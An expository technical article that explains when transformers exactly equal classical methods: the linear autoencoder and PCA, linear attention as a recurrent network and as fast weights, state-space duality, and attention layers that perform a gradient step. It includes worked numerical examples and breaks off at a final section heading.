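# Exact equivalences between transformers and classical methods that hold only for simplified models

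## What does it mean for a network to equal a classical method exactly?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), keeps a vector for each of them and, in a language model, outputs probabilities for the next token. Today's large language models are mostly transformers. Training sets a model's weights, often billions of them, and the code that runs the model reveals little about the procedure those weights implement. One way to identify that procedure is to prove that the network computes the same function as a method people already understand. Researchers have proved such equivalences between transformers and a step of gradient descent (nudging a predictor in the direction that reduces its error), a recurrent update (revising a fixed-size memory at each token), an n-gram table (counts of which word follows which) and an associative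 memory (which returns the stored pattern closest to a cue).

Many of these proofs apply only to simplified transformers, not to the models in use. A full transformer has many layers, softmax attention, MLP blocks, residual connections and normalisation, while a simplified variant lacks one or more of these. A conditional identity is an exact equation between a network and a classical method that holds only under stated restrictions, such as leaving out one of these features.

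### The transformer block

A transformer keeps one running vector per token, the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of blocks that share a design but have their own weights. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) writes the block of a modern language model in two lines, which in slightly different notation are

$$Z = X + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(X)), \qquad X' = Z + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(Z)).$$

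Each row of $X$ is the vector of one token. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes each part of the Llama family of open models, and *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) does the same for GPT-2 and the original 2017 transformer.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention head computes three linear images of every normalised vector $n_t$: a query $q_t = W_Q n_t$, a key $k_t = W_K n_t$ and a value $v_t = W_V n_t$. With queries of length $d_h$, the head's output at position $t$ is

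$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts}\, v_s, \qquad \alpha_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t^\top k_s/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t^\top k_r/\sqrt{d_h})}.$$

The fraction is the softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that sum to one. The restriction to $s \le t$ excludes later tokens. Several heads run in parallel, and a matrix $W_O$ maps their concatenated outputs back into the residual stream.

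Each attention and MLP block adds its output to the residual stream, so at any depth the stream equals the initial embedding plus the outputs of all earlier blocks.

The MLP block transforms each token's vector separately. In GPT-2 it is $W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1 n + b_1) + b_2$, where GELU is a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the identity for large positive ones. Llama models use a gated version, $W_{\text{down}}(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}} n) \odot W_{\text{up}} n)$, which applies a similar function, SiLU, to one linear transformation of $n$ and multiplies the result entry by entry with another.

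Layer norm puts a token's vector on a standard scale before it enters attention or the MLP block. GPT-2 subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and offset. Llama uses RMSNorm, which maps a vector $h$ with $d$ entries to $\sqrt{d}\,h/\lVert h\rVert$, keeping its direction and discarding its length. The 2017 design normalises after each residual addition instead of before each block, as Phuong and Hutter's pseudocode shows, so its residual stream is not a plain running sum.

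### Five kinds of condition

The restrictions on a conditional identity fall into five kinds, and a single theorem often carries several of them.

1. Parts removed. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) obtains "attention-only" transformers by setting both MLP matrices to zero. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) leaves out normalisation "for simplicity of presentation", adding that the constructions would need only a straightforward change to work with unit-length vectors.
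2. Weights of a special form. The equation holds for a weight construction, a hand-chosen setting of the weights. *Transformers are Efficient Compilers, Provably* (2024), for instance, has a step in which attention outputs zero at every layer, so that only the token-by-token MLP computation remains.
3. A special input format. In in-context linear regression the prompt holds pairs $(x, y)$ from a linear function and the model predicts $y$ for a new $x$; the construction that turns attention into a gradient step needs each $x$ in the same token as its $y$.
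4. A special data distribution. The equation may need inputs with a particular covariance, say, or independent Gaussian inputs.
5. A special training objective. Here the claim is about the weights that minimise one particular loss, and another loss can have a minimum somewhere else.

Removing a transformer's MLP blocks is equivalent to setting all their weights to zero, since they then add nothing to the residual stream. An attention-only model that keeps its softmax and layer norm is therefore a special case of the full architecture. But no choice of weights removes the softmax or the normalisation, so a theorem about linear attention, which uses the raw query-key products as attention weights, is about a different architecture.

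How much an omission matters also depends on whether the claim is about a construction or a trained model. Leaving out layer norm may make little difference to a construction. In trained Llama and Qwen models, though, Sun and colleagues found that one or two early blocks write extreme values into the residual stream for a few tokens. Normalisation then turns these tokens into nearly constant vectors, and many heads place a disproportionate share of their attention on them. Changing the normalisation could suppress the extreme values without hurting language modelling, but the concentrated attention remained. So the norm affects the trained model's internal representations, even where language modelling doesn't depend on that effect.

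### The linear autoencoder and principal component analysis

The autoencoder, an older and much simpler network, is a short example of all this. Its encoder compresses an input of $n$ numbers into $k$ hidden units, with $k$ smaller than $n$, and its decoder reconstructs the input from them. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard statistical method for the same task. It finds the $k$ perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, which are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix with the $k$ largest eigenvalues, and keeps only the data's coordinates along them.

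Take away the autoencoder's nonlinearity and the encoder is a matrix $B$ and the decoder a matrix $A$. Training minimises the squared error

$$E(A,B) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - ABx \rVert^2.$$

Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved that at the minimum the product $AB$ is the orthogonal projection onto the top $k$ principal directions. The remaining error is the sum of the eigenvalues left out. Every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle, so a descent method can't get trapped in a worse local minimum, although it could in principle stall at a saddle. Bourlard and Kamp (1988), in *Auto-association by multilayer perceptrons and singular value decomposition*, had already found the same optimum using singular value decomposition.

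Take two-dimensional data with mean zero, in which $x_1$ has variance 4, $x_2$ has variance 1 and the two are uncorrelated. The covariance matrix is $\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$. Allow one hidden unit, and suppose the decoder points along a unit vector $v$ at angle $\theta$ to the first axis. For each data point the best code is the number $h$ that minimises $\lVert x - hv\rVert^2$, which is $h = v^\top x$. The average error is then

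$$5 - v^\top \mathrm{diag}(4,1)\, v = 5 - (4\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta) = 4 - 3\cos^2\theta.$$

The error is smallest at $\theta = 0$, where it equals 1, the variance of the discarded coordinate. At $\theta = 90°$, which is one of the saddles, the network keeps the wrong axis and the error is 4. Any small turn of $v$ from there lowers the error.

The optimal network thus sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_1, 0)$, exactly as PCA with one component does. They also give the same output on new inputs. Baldi and Hornik note that the network's distortion of an unseen pattern is that pattern's distance to the principal subspace. But PCA computes eigenvectors directly, while the network is trained by gradient descent, and Baldi and Hornik rate the usual eigenvector algorithms above gradient descent for this problem.

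This equivalence depends on four of the five kinds of condition; the weights need no special form. The network omits the nonlinearity. The input format requires the target to equal the input and the data to have mean zero, though bias terms in the network can replace subtracting the mean. The data's covariance must have a gap between the last eigenvalue kept and the first one dropped. With covariance $\mathrm{diag}(1,1)$, every direction would do equally well, so there would be no unique first principal direction. Baldi and Hornik assume an invertible covariance with distinct eigenvalues and regard this as mild, since random matrices satisfy it with probability one. The objective is squared error, and the equivalence holds at its global minimum.

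### Equal functions and unequal weights

In the worked example, the encoder can be $B = (a, 0)$ and the decoder $A = (1/a, 0)^\top$ for any nonzero $a$, because

$$AB = \begin{pmatrix} 1/a \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} a & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The hidden unit holds $a x_1$, while PCA's first component is $x_1$. With $k$ hidden units, the pair $AC$ and $C^{-1}B$ computes the same function as $A$ and $B$ for any invertible $k \times k$ matrix $C$, so each hidden unit can hold a mixture of all the principal components. Baldi and Hornik expected training to produce a rather "random" looking $C$. They give this as the main reason why earlier simulations had not revealed the link to PCA in the weights, even though the functions were equal.

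In 2018, Plaut published a theorem that one can read the principal directions themselves off a trained linear autoencoder, and his experiments agreed. This surprised Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (*Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, 2019), because the freedom in $C$ rules it out for plain squared error. They looked at the code and found that its training objective included a common penalty on the size of the weights, $\lambda(\lVert A\rVert^2 + \lVert B\rVert^2)$. The theorem was false as stated, and Plaut retracted it after they wrote to him. The experimental results were correct for the objective with the penalty.

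Kunin and colleagues then showed that the penalty forces the encoder to be the transpose of the decoder. This leaves only rotations and reflections of the hidden units free, and the principal directions appear as the decoder's left singular vectors. The penalty also changes the function the network computes. In the example with covariance $\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$ and $\lambda = 1$, the two weights, previously $a$ and $1/a$ with $a$ free, must now be equal, and their product is $1 - \lambda/4 = 3/4$. The network therefore returns $(\tfrac34 x_1, 0)$, with a reconstruction error of 1.25. For $\lambda$ of 4 or more, it returns zero for every input. Such shrinkage is characteristic of probabilistic PCA, a Bayesian relative of the classical method, so adding the penalty changes which classical method the network resembles. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*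 (2020) removes the remaining rotational freedom by penalizing each hidden unit by a different amount.

Transformers have the same freedom inside each attention head. The scores depend on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, so replacing $W_Q$ by $MW_Q$ and $W_K$ by $(M^{-1})^\top W_K$ for any invertible $M$ leaves the outputs unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists this symmetry along with a similar one for the value and output matrices and the freedom to reorder the heads. According to *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026), outside a negligible set of weights, two sets of multi-head attention weights give the same function only if a symmetry group of this kind relates them. Llama rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position before comparing them, so only those $M$ that commute with the rotations leave its outputs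 unchanged. Anyone who compares a trained model's weights with a weight construction has to account for these symmetries first.

Matching internal activity also doesn't establish that two networks do the same thing. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) shows that two-layer linear networks can have similar hidden representations but compute different functions, or compute the same function with different representations. Requiring robustness to noise in the weights narrows the set of solutions that compute the same function. In the two-dimensional example, independent noise of small variance $s^2$ on all four weights adds about $(8a^2 + 5/a^2)s^2$ to the error, which is smallest when $a$ is near $\pm 0.89$. A network that has to tolerate such noise will therefore not have $a = 100$, even though it would compute the same function without noise.

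### Exact identities, limits and existence proofs

Bourlard and Kamp showed that, for squared error, the link with PCA largely holds even when the hidden unit is nonlinear, provided the decoder stays linear. The worked example shows why. Given the decoder direction $v$, the best code for every data point was $v^\top x$, a linear function of the input. This is true regardless of the encoder, so no nonlinear encoder can get below an error of 1 in that example.

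It can come as close as one likes. Let the hidden unit apply the S-shaped function $\tanh$, and use the free scale to make $a$ small. The reconstruction of the first coordinate is

$$\tfrac{1}{a}\tanh(a x_1) \approx x_1 - \tfrac{1}{3}a^2 x_1^3,$$

and for ordinary data the error approaches 1 as $a$ shrinks, without ever reaching it. This needs separate weights for encoder and decoder, because the decoder has to grow while the encoder shrinks.

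*A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues, 2026) studies an autoencoder with one hidden unit, whose encoder and decoder share a single weight vector. The paper restates that the linear version equals PCA for any data distribution. The nonlinear version can no longer match PCA by making $a$ small, because the weights are shared, and the two methods give different results. The data contain two hidden factors that depend on each other but are uncorrelated, as a symmetric variable and its square are. The covariance matrix reveals the direction of only one factor, so PCA and the linear autoencoder miss the other. With a suitable nonlinearity, the network learns both directions, but its reconstruction error on held-out data is higher than the linear network's. A network with $\tanh$ misses the second direction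 when the dependence is quadratic, as in the example above, but finds it when the dependence first appears at third order.

Three kinds of result are easy to confuse. In an exact identity, the network and the classical method give the same output for every admissible input, at the network's actual size. In a limit result, the difference between their outputs vanishes only as some quantity, such as a dimension or a weight scale, goes to infinity or zero. An existence proof shows that some setting of the weights makes the network carry out the method, but not whether training finds that setting.

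The restated PCA result of Conde Mendes and colleagues is exact in every dimension, but their analysis of the nonlinear network applies as the dimension goes to infinity. The $\tanh$ network above reaches PCA only as $a$ goes to zero. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* and *Transformers are Efficient Compilers, Provably* prove by construction that suitable weights exist. Baldi and Hornik could prove more for the linear autoencoder because they had identified every point where training can come to rest, and only the PCA solution among them is a minimum.

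## What does attention become when the softmax is removed?

Without its nonlinearity, the autoencoder reduced to a single matrix, the product $AB$. Removing the softmax from an attention head similarly reduces everything in the head's context to one matrix, whose size doesn't depend on the length of the prompt.

### Regrouping the sum

Without the softmax, the score $k_s^\top q_t$ is itself the weight on the value $v_s$. (The division by $\sqrt{d_h}$ only rescales the scores, so the formulas and examples below omit it.) The output is then

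$$o_t = \sum_{s\le t} v_s\,(k_s^\top q_t) = \Big(\sum_{s\le t} v_s k_s^\top\Big)\, q_t = S_t\, q_t.$$

The query has moved outside the sum, which the associativity of matrix multiplication permits. Inside the sum is the outer product $v_s k_s^\top$, a matrix holding every entry of the value times every entry of the key. No query appears in $S_t$, so the model can build it before it knows what it will have to look up, adding one term per token:

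$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad S_0 = 0.$$

If queries, keys and values have 64 entries each, $S_t$ has 4,096 entries after any number of tokens. A softmax head has to store 128 numbers per token, or 12.8 million after 100,000 tokens. The regrouping is exact for all weights, inputs and sequence lengths, although on a real computer the two computations can give different results because of rounding.

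Suppose a two-token prompt has keys $k_1 = (1,0)$ and $k_2 = (1,1)$, scalar values $v_1 = 3$ and $v_2 = 5$, and the query $q = (0,1)$. The scores are 0 and 1, so linear attention gives $0\cdot 3 + 1\cdot 5 = 5$. Computing the state first gives $3\,(1,0) + 5\,(1,1) = (8,5)$, and its dot product with $q$ is again 5. Softmax attention exponentiates the scores to 1 and $e$, then normalizes them to weights of 0.27 and 0.73, which gives an output of about 4.46.

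Now add a third token with $k_3 = (0,2)$ and $v_3 = 1$. Its score is 2, so linear attention adds 2 to the old output and gets 7, leaving the first two tokens' contributions unchanged. Under the softmax, the first two weights fall to 0.09 and 0.24, and the output drops to 2.16. A softmax output is a weighted average of the values, so it can't leave their range, whereas the linear output of 7 is larger than any of them.

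*Softmax Linear Attention* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes this loss as the end of competition between tokens. Xu, Lin and colleagues also point to a second loss, which is that a longer query vector no longer makes attention more selective. With the original two tokens and $q = (0,10)$, softmax attention gives nearly all the weight to the second token and outputs 5.00, while linear attention only multiplies its output by ten.

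### Linear attention as a recurrent network

Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, gave up only the exponential in the softmax. They replaced $\exp(q^\top k)$ by $\phi(q)^\top\phi(k)$, where the feature map $\phi$ is a fixed function applied to queries and keys separately, and kept the division by the sum. A second running sum supplies the denominator:

$$o_t = \frac{S_t\,\phi(q_t)}{z_t^\top \phi(q_t)}, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t\,\phi(k_t)^\top, \qquad z_t = z_{t-1} + \phi(k_t).$$

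Their $\phi$ adds one to each positive entry and exponentiates the others, which keeps all the weights positive. In the two-token example, it turns the keys into $(2,1)$ and $(2,2)$ and the query into $(1,2)$. The weights are then 0.4 and 0.6, and the output is 4.2. Adding the third token would lower those weights to 0.24 and 0.35.

So tokens can compete even when the memory is finite, and Xu and colleagues' diagnosis on this point applies only to linear attention without the denominator. Their point about query length still largely applies with the denominator. They prove that if $\phi$ scales with its input, as $\max(0,x)$ does, lengthening the query does not change the normalised weights. With the feature map of Katharopoulos and colleagues, the weights shift only a little. As the query grows along the direction $(0,1)$, they approach one third and two thirds, and the output cannot exceed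 4.33.

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one token at a time and carries a hidden state from each step to the next. Katharopoulos and colleagues write an entire transformer layer in this form. The hidden state consists of $S_t$ and $z_t$, and the layer applies the residual connection and the MLP to the current token's output. The recurrence runs over tokens rather than layers. The layer can still process all positions in parallel during training, when the whole text is available, and updating its state during generation takes a constant amount of computation per token.

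Attention without the softmax is an unusually restricted RNN. In older RNNs such as the LSTM, the new state is a nonlinear function of the old one. Here, the layer adds an update that does not depend on the old state, because $k_t$ and $v_t$ depend only on the layer's current input. Earlier tokens can affect the update only through the layers below.

### Linear attention as fast weights

In Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, the same equations lead to a different classical method. A fast weight programmer, which Schmidhuber introduced in 1991, consists of two networks. The "slow" network has ordinary weights, fixed after training. For each input $x_t$ it computes two vectors, $a_t$ and $b_t$, and uses their outer product to change the weights of the "fast" network:

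$$F_t = \sigma\big(F_{t-1} + a_t b_t^\top\big), \qquad y_t = F_t\, x_t.$$

If $a_t = v_t$ and $b_t = k_t$, the fast weights $F_t$ are almost the same as the state $S_t$. The equivalence also requires the activation function $\sigma$ to be the identity and the fast network to read a query $W_Q x_t$ instead of $x_t$ itself, which the 1991 version read. Schlag and colleagues qualify their claim of formal equivalence with "apart from normalisation" because the early systems had no counterpart to $z_t$.

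The observation predates 2021. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits Ba and colleagues with showing in 2016 that unnormalised attention is equivalent to the fast weight programmers of the 1990s. Even older memories stored pairs of patterns as sums of outer products, but they used patterns supplied from outside and rules fixed in advance. In Schmidhuber's fast weight programmers, the network learned through gradient descent what to store, just as a transformer learns to produce its keys and values.

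Both names describe the same function. The recurrent reading explains why generation takes little compute. In the fast-weight reading, $S_t$ is a set of weights that the prompt rewrites, which raises the question of how much such a matrix can store.

### Why softmax attention has no finite state

Softmax attention would fit the same scheme if some feature map satisfied $\phi(q)^\top\phi(k) = \exp(q^\top k)$. One does exist, and the power series of the exponential shows what it looks like:

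$$\exp(q^\top k) = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \frac{(q^\top k)^n}{n!} = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n!}\,\big(q^{\otimes n}\big)^\top \big(k^{\otimes n}\big).$$

Here $q^{\otimes n}$ lists every product of $n$ entries of $q$, with repeats allowed, so it has $d^n$ entries when $q$ has $d$. *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (Mongaras and Larson, 2025) regroups each term as before, which turns the numerator of softmax attention into a sum of infinitely many recurrent networks. The $n$-th network has the state $\sum_s v_s (k_s^{\otimes n})^\top$. The denominator expands in the same way.

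Stopping the series early gives an approximation with a finite state. In the two-token example, the constant term alone gives the plain average of the values, 4. Including the terms up to $n = 1$, 2 and 3 gives 4.33, 4.43 and 4.45, compared with the exact value of 4.46. Mongaras and Larson call linear attention a first-order approximation of softmax attention, which slightly overstates the match because linear attention has the $n=1$ term but lacks the constant one.

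The state grows quickly with the order. *2Mamba2Furious* (2026) gives its size at order $p$ as roughly $d^p$ times the length of a value, where $d$ is the length of a key, before any savings from repeated products. With 64-entry keys, order 2 needs 4,096 features and order 10 needs about $10^{18}$. When Mongaras and Larson trained language models of about 300 million parameters, they needed terms up to order 10 to bring the training loss close to indistinguishable from that of softmax attention. They summed powers of the scores directly, which avoids the large state but requires the model to keep every key.

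No finite-dimensional feature maps can reproduce the exponential exactly. Suppose queries and keys are single numbers, and the inner product of two feature maps with $D$ entries each equaled $\exp(qk)$. Take $D+1$ different queries $q_i$ and the keys $j = 0, 1, \dots, D$. The matrix of exponentiated scores has entries $(e^{q_i})^j$, so it is a Vandermonde matrix, which has rank $D+1$ because the $q_i$ differ. But a matrix of inner products between vectors with $D$ entries has rank at most $D$, so the two matrices can't be equal. Dividing each row by its sum, as the softmax does, doesn't change the rank, so the same argument applies to the attention weights.

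Katharopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their recurrent form covers softmax attention only "in theory", because the infinite feature map rules out computing it that way. Ren and Liu (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, also write a softmax layer as a matrix applied to $\phi(q)$, omitting residual connections and layer norm for simplicity. They define $\phi$ as a map into $d_r$ dimensions and mention the feature map of Katharopoulos and colleagues as a possible choice. But their equation is exact only if $d_r$ is infinite, and any finite choice describes a different attention layer. Random features, another common choice, approach the softmax as their number goes to infinity, so they make the equation exact only in the limit.

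The exponential therefore prevents a finite state. Experiments by Mongaras and Larson suggest that it also matters more for performance than the exact denominator. When they kept the exponential and replaced the denominator with an ordinary vector norm of the output, the loss curve closely followed the softmax model's. Replacing the exponential with a product of $\max(0,x)$ features made the loss clearly worse, even with the norm in place.

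### How many associations the state can hold

Reading the state with one of the stored keys returns the right value plus interference from the others:

$$S\,k_j = \lVert k_j\rVert^2\, v_j + \sum_{i\ne j} (k_i^\top k_j)\, v_i.$$

If the keys are perpendicular and have length one, the second term vanishes and retrieval is perfect. In the two-token example they are not perpendicular, and reading with $k_1$ gives 8, the sum of 3 and 5. A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so Schlag and colleagues put the memory's capacity at $d$ associations, where $d$ is the length of $\phi(k)$.

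Perpendicular keys are sufficient but not necessary. The query $(1,-1)$ is perpendicular to $k_2$, and reading the state $(8,5)$ with it gives exactly $v_1 = 3$. A model that learns its queries separately from its keys can therefore recover up to $d$ values from any linearly independent keys. After the third token, the state $(8,7)$ still contains only two numbers, and no linear readout can recover three arbitrary values from them. The state can hold more than $d$ associations only with some error.

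Schlag and colleagues tested this on a task in which the model reads a sequence of key-value pairs, with no key repeated, and then has to return the value for one of the keys. Each key had 64 entries. Linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs. With a feature map that enlarges the keys to 128, 256 or 384 entries, errors began near those numbers of pairs instead. Random features did not reach zero error at any number of pairs. Softmax attention did best, although it had trouble converging fully with more than 500 keys.

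On real text the limit is less sharp. Schlag and colleagues also trained language models on Wikipedia articles with a context of 384 words, far more than the 32 key dimensions in each head. Linear attention reached a perplexity of 33.0, against 29.6 for the softmax (perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next word, so lower is better). When they let the state accumulate without resetting it, perplexity rose above 260. Replacing plain addition with the delta rule, which corrects the value already stored under a key, brought it down to 29.4. Overfilling may not be the only cause of the increase, since the running denominator also grows without limit. But removing the denominator from plain linear attention raised perplexity further, to above 1,600.

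### Which state-space models equal masked attention

Plain addition never forgets anything. State-space models, a family of recurrent models whose form comes from control theory, let the state fade or change between tokens. With input $x_t$, state $h_t$ and output $y_t$,

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^\top h_t.$$

Suppose the state matrix is a scalar times the identity, $A_t = a_t I$. Writing out the recurrence then gives

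$$y_t = \sum_{s\le t} (a_t a_{t-1}\cdots a_{s+1})\,(C_t^\top B_s)\, x_s.$$

This is attention without the softmax, with $C_t$ as the query, $B_s$ as the key and $x_s$ as the value. The product of scalars multiplies each score. Arranged in a table over $t$ and $s$, these products form a mask that Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, call 1-semiseparable. Their name for the correspondence is state-space duality.

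If every $a_t$ equals 1, the mask only excludes later tokens and the model is ordinary linear attention. With $a_2 = 1/2$ in the two-token example, the state becomes $\tfrac12(3,0) + (5,5) = (6.5, 5)$, and reading it with $(1,0)$ gives 6.5 instead of the 8 from linear attention. In Mamba-2, the model that Dao and Gu built on this result, each $a_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the input, so the model can learn when to reduce the weight of earlier tokens.

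Dao and Gu also prove a converse. If masked attention without softmax has a recurrence that looks back only a bounded number of steps, its mask must belong to the broader class of semiseparable matrices, which are defined by low-rank blocks. They note that the correspondence holds only for certain kinds of attention, which do not include softmax attention.

The duality is useful in practice because it gives two algorithms for the same function. For $T$ tokens and state dimension $N$, the attention form takes on the order of $T^2N$ operations and the recurrent form on the order of $TN^2$. Dao and Gu split the sequence into chunks, use the attention form within each chunk and pass a state from one chunk to the next. The combined algorithm runs two to eight times faster than the optimised recurrence of the original Mamba.

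If the diagonal entries of $A_t$ differ, each coordinate of the state fades at its own rate, and one mask may no longer be enough. *On Structured State-Space Duality* extends the correspondence to such diagonal models, gives an exact condition for when a state-space model has a masked-attention form, and shows that the duality doesn't carry over to standard softmax attention. In *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models*, Rochau (2026) shows that one fixed change of coordinates makes other models diagonal exactly when their state matrices all commute and are each diagonalisable. This excludes typical models based on the delta rule.

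Rochau adds a condition that is easy to miss: each token's query and key must depend on that token alone (or on a fixed window of recent inputs). Otherwise the mask loses its meaning. For nonzero scalars, let $P_t = a_1 a_2\cdots a_t$. Then

$$(a_t\cdots a_{s+1})\,C_t^\top B_s = (P_t C_t)^\top (B_s/P_s),$$

and the model with forgetting has turned into plain linear attention. But its new queries and keys now depend on the entire sequence up to that point. More generally, if a change of coordinates may depend on the whole past, any state-space model with invertible state matrices reduces to one that never forgets.

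### What each identity keeps and drops

| Identity | Keeps | Drops or requires |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer layer as an RNN (Katharopoulos and colleagues) | Weights that sum to one, residual connection, MLP | No exponential of the score |
| Attention as fast weights (Schlag and colleagues) | Learned queries, keys and values | No exponential and no denominator; no activation function in the 1991 update |
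| Softmax attention as a sum of RNNs (Mongaras and Larson) | Exponential and denominator | An infinite state |
| State-space model as masked attention (Dao and Gu) | Queries, keys and values, plus learned forgetting | No exponential and no denominator; state matrix a scalar times the identity |

The rest of the transformer block can stay. Katharopoulos and colleagues omit layer norm from their formula for the layer, but like the MLP it acts on one token at a time, so the layer is still recurrent when it is included. Stacking layers also preserves the recurrence, because each head in each layer keeps its own state. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads, each with 64-entry keys and values, would be a single recurrent network carrying about 4.2 million numbers from token to token, plus the running denominators.

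## When does an attention layer perform a step of gradient descent?

The state of a linear attention layer, $\sum_i v_i k_i^\top$, is a sum of outer products. One step of gradient descent on a linear regression problem changes the regression weights by a sum of the same form. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) used this similarity to explain in-context learning, where a network improves at a task using examples in the prompt, with no change to its stored weights. They proposed that the attention layers fit a small model to the examples by gradient descent while the network runs.

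### The gradient step written as attention

The prompt holds $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and a query $x_q$. A linear model predicts $y$ as $Wx$, with the loss

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N \lVert W x_i - y_i\rVert^2.$$

Starting from weights $W_0$, one step with learning rate $\eta$ changes them by

$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N (W_0 x_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top,$$

and the prediction for the query becomes $W_0 x_q + \Delta W x_q$. Each term of the sum is the outer product of an error and an input. A linear attention layer computes the same sum if its values are the errors and its keys are the inputs.

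Proposition 1 of the paper gives weights that achieve this. Each example occupies one token, with $x_i$ stacked on $y_i$, and the query token is $x_q$ stacked on $-W_0 x_q$. In block form the matrices are

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ W_0 & -I\end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N}\,I,$$

where the projection $P$ takes the place of the output matrix $W_O$. The key and query matrices pick out $x$, and the value matrix returns the error $W_0 x_i - y_i$. With the residual connection, the layer turns token $j$ into

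$$\begin{pmatrix} x_j\\ y_j\end{pmatrix} + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \begin{pmatrix} 0\\ W_0x_i - y_i\end{pmatrix} x_i^\top x_j = \begin{pmatrix} x_j\\ y_j - \Delta W x_j\end{pmatrix}.$$

The lower part of the query token becomes $-(W_0 + \Delta W)x_q$, which is the negative of the prediction after the gradient step. Multiplying by $-1$ at the end gives the prediction itself.

The layer also subtracts $\Delta W x_j$ from each example's target, so the example tokens hold the residuals after the step. A second copy of the layer can therefore take the second step, and $K$ copies take $K$ steps.

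### A worked example

For example, the pairs $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ lie on the line $y = 2x$. If the weight starts at 0, the gradient is $\tfrac12\,[(0-2)\cdot 1 + (0-4)\cdot 2] = -5$. A step with a learning rate of 0.4 changes the weight to 2, so the prediction for the query $x_q = 3$ is 6.

In the attention layer, the keys are 1 and 2, so the query 3 gives scores of 3 and 6. The values are $-2$ and $-4$, and the weighted sum is $-6 - 24 = -30$. The projection multiplies this by $0.4/2 = 0.2$ to give $-6$, and reversing the sign gives 6, the same prediction as gradient descent. The example tokens become $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$ because the gradient step fits both examples exactly.

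A rate of 0.4 reaches the answer in one step only because it is the inverse of the mean squared input, 2.5. With a rate of 0.2, the first layer gives a prediction of 3 and changes the examples to $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$. The second layer raises the prediction to 4.5, exactly as a second gradient step would.

The learning rate is part of the network's weights, so it can't adapt to the prompt. On the pairs $(2,4)$ and $(4,8)$, which lie on the same line, a rate of 0.4 overshoots to a weight of 8 and a prediction of 24. A step of gradient descent with that rate gives the same result, because the identity guarantees that the layer matches the gradient step even when the step is a bad one.

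### The conditions

1. There is no softmax. With one, the same scores could only produce a weighted average of the values, multiplied by a constant.
2. Each token contains both $x_i$ and $y_i$, because the outer product needs the key and the value to come from the same token. In ordinary text an input and its answer are separate tokens, so an earlier layer would have to join them.
3. Keys and values come from the example tokens only, or else $W_0 = 0$. With $W_0 = 1$ in the worked example, the query token is $(3,-3)$. If it also attended to itself, the prediction would be $-4.8$ instead of 6. With $W_0 = 0$ its value is zero and it does no harm. In a second layer, though, the query token already holds a prediction, so a stack of layers needs the exclusion even with a zero start.
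4. The query token contains the starting prediction, $-W_0x_q$. With $W_0 = 0$ this is just a zero.
5. The projection depends on the number of examples. If each pair in the worked example appears twice and $P$ stays at 0.2, the sum doubles and the prediction is 12.
6. The loss is the squared error, whose gradient contains an error that is linear in the token. In logistic regression the error is $\sigma(W_0x_i) - y_i$, with $\sigma$ an S-shaped function, and no value matrix can compute that unless $W_0 = 0$.
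7. No normalisation precedes the layer. RMSNorm would turn $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ into the same vector, and would make a query of 3 indistinguishable from a query of 30.
8. In a stack, every example attends to every other, whereas language models exclude later tokens. That exclusion doesn't affect a single layer, because the query comes last. In the two-layer example with a rate of 0.2, however, the first pair would miss the second pair's contribution, and the prediction would be 4.74 instead of 4.5.

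Later papers have reused the proposition with varying caution. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) restates it with a list of assumptions, notes that practical transformers violate them, and warns against using the construction to explain in-context learning in practice. *In-Context Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies it to systems that look up documents before answering, but states that it is not a literal model of them. *RAPO* (2026), a paper on safety training, uses it to analyse chains of safety reasoning. Those chains are ordinary text generated by softmax models and contain no regression pairs, so the proposition can serve only as an analogy there.

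### What one trained layer learns

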